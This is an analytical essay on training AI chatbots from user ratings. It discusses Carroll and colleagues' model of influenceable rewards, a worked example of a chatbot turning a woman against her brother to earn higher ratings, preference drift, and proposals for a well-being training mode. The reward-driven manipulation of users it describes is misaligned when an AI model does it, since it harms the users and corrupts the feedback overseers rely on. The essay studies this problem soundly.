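An automatic program graded the code in these experiments, so the results don't directly concern human preferences. But a model could learn to seek any kind of reward. A model trained on annotators' choices might learn to write whatever annotators approve of, and one trained on well-being questionnaires might learn to get people to fill them in favourably. Replacing preferences with a better target would not remove this problem.

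### A system that changes its judges

Economists also struggle to judge welfare from preferences that somebody has shaped, such as teenagers' wish for a skin cream. But an economist evaluating a product or policy usually doesn't shape those preferences. When developers train an AI system on users' ratings, the system talks to the people who rate it, and training reinforces whatever raises their ratings, which can include changing what they want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, concludes that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, since AI can satisfy wants that it helped to create.

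Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this problem mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores every action. In their version, the reward also depends on the person's state of mind, written $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. If the person always judges by their state of mind at the time, then over two steps training maximises

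$$R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1),$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the system's actions, and $\theta_1$ may depend on $a_0$.

For example, a woman who has fallen out with her brother talks to a chatbot about it for two weeks. Each week the chatbot can give balanced advice or take her side, and she rates the advice out of 10. At first she would give balanced advice a 7 and one-sided advice a 5, because she finds it unfair to her brother. A week of one-sided advice turns her against him. From then on she would give one-sided advice a 10 and balanced advice a 3.

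| Advice in both weeks | Her ratings | Total | Total by her original view | Total by her view at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 7 and 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| One-sided | 5 and 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

Switching between the two kinds of advice gives a total of 12 or 8, so one-sided advice in both weeks earns the highest total. Training on the total would produce a chatbot that turns her against her brother, even though she originally preferred balanced advice for both weeks. Training on the first week alone would produce balanced advice. The longer horizon causes the problem here because it makes a bad rating in the first week worth accepting for a better one in the second. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, maximising such ratings over a long enough period always rewards influence. They add that shortening the period can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

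These numbers could describe good influence as well as bad. Suppose the brother has been stealing from her, and she keeps making excuses for him. The same table could then describe a chatbot that helps her face the facts. Carroll and colleagues make this point with an example in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They show that other stories with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. To tell good influence from bad, a developer needs some standard besides the person's preferences, because the system changes those.

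Judging everything by the person's original preferences removes the incentive in the woman's case but creates another problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They compare eight ways to choose among a person's past, present and future preferences. Each either leaves an incentive for undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that in many settings it does nothing.

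Training on annotators' comparisons of single responses gives a language model little incentive to change people's minds. The reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so changing someone's mind can't raise the language model's score. The incentive is stronger when developers train on the same users' ratings over many conversations.

Feedback can also drift without any such incentive, if each new version of a model learns from people whom the last version influenced. Suppose 20 percent of users have already turned against their brothers and the rest have the woman's original view. Balanced advice then gets an average rating of 6.2, and one-sided advice gets 6.0. If the share rises to 25 percent, one-sided advice gets 6.25 and balanced advice gets 6.0, and a model trained to give one-sided advice will change more users' minds.

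Carroll and colleagues' examples show what training would reward, but not how often chatbots influence people in this way. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts suggests that they at least can. After eight rounds of conversation, the two groups were about one point apart on a seven-point scale of how right they thought they had been, although nobody checked whether the difference lasted.

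### A mode trained for well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Preferences would remain the objective for work such as coding and summarising, where people can judge success at once. In the new mode, users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

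Training such a mode is difficult because the results arrive late. If a marriage improves three months after forty conversations, it is hard to know which responses helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's side, or offering sympathy without endorsing everything the user says. Researchers would still have to check that these qualities lead to better outcomes. For the second, developers could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward before the outcome is known. The third is a comparison of whole conversations by their results, favouring those that left people with fewer regrets or a clearer view of their situation.

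Anderson and colleagues would measure results with voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. For studies of the mode as a whole, they suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They accept that the answers will be noisy and private, and they want companies to collect as little data as possible.

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, letting the model see personal information about users raised their well-being at follow-up by 0.05, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.08 even with about two thousand people. One person's answers would therefore be so noisy that they would reveal almost nothing about the effect of one conversation.

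The measures can also conflict. Leaving a comfortable job for a harder and more worthwhile one might lower someone's mood and strengthen their sense of purpose. Anderson and colleagues avoid committing to any single theory of well-being, which works as long as the theories agree. When they conflict, as in this example, the company would have to decide how much weight to give mood and purpose.

Making the coaching mode optional answers much of the anti-paternalist argument, because people get a coach only if they ask for one. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism remains, since the default setting and the names of the modes can steer people.

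It is also unclear what an assistant should do when people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. If she can always overrule the assistant, it gives way just when she had wanted it to refuse, but if she can't, it enforces a wish she no longer has. An optional mode also doesn't help people who enjoy flattery and never turn it on.

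### Whether better-informed preferences would be enough

A defender of neutrality about well-being can accept all the evidence about sycophancy and still argue that developers are asking users the wrong questions at the wrong time. On this view, developers should show users both the flattering reply and the alternative, point out what the flattering one leaves out, and ask a month later which they would rather have had. Training would then follow users' considered preferences, and no company would need a theory of what is good for users.

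Some of this is plausible. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people may change their preferences once they can see the sycophancy, just as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Anderson and colleagues come close to this position, because the outcomes in their most expensive method include regret, which reflects a later preference.

The case of the woman who fell out with her brother is difficult for the defender. Judged by her view at the end, one-sided advice is worth 20, while balanced advice would have been worth 14 if she had received it instead. Waiting for her later judgment therefore increases the reward for steering her. More information may not help if she now takes every fact about her brother as evidence against him. The defender could use the preferences she had before she met the chatbot, but these would also count against a chatbot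 that helped her discover a theft.

A trial could show how much this matters. Researchers would train three copies of the same starting model: one on immediate ratings, another on informed comparisons made a month later, and the third on measures of well-being. They would randomly assign people who regularly seek personal advice to one of the three models and follow them for at least six months. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, is a possible precedent. The trial would need at least a thousand people per group to detect an effect as small as the 0.05 that Luettgau and colleagues found.

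The researchers would need outcomes that a model can't improve just by changing how people talk about their lives. They could keep some well-being questionnaires out of training, record whether participants were speaking again to people they had quarrelled with, and ask those people about the state of the relationship. Before the trial, participants would write down what they hoped to achieve. Afterwards, they would judge their own conversations, and people from the other two groups would judge them too, without knowing which model had taken part.

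If the model trained on later, informed comparisons did as well on these outcomes as the one trained on well-being, developers could keep preferences as the objective and change how they collect them. If its users instead approved of it but fared worse, and people from the other groups disapproved of its conversations, that would be good evidence that the model had shaped the preferences it was learning from. If neither model did better than the one trained on immediate ratings, either sycophancy does less lasting harm than Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest or neither remedy works.

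These results could guide a developer, but they would not settle the dispute about what well-being is. Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction view could still say that users who approved on reflection were better off, whatever the questionnaires showed.
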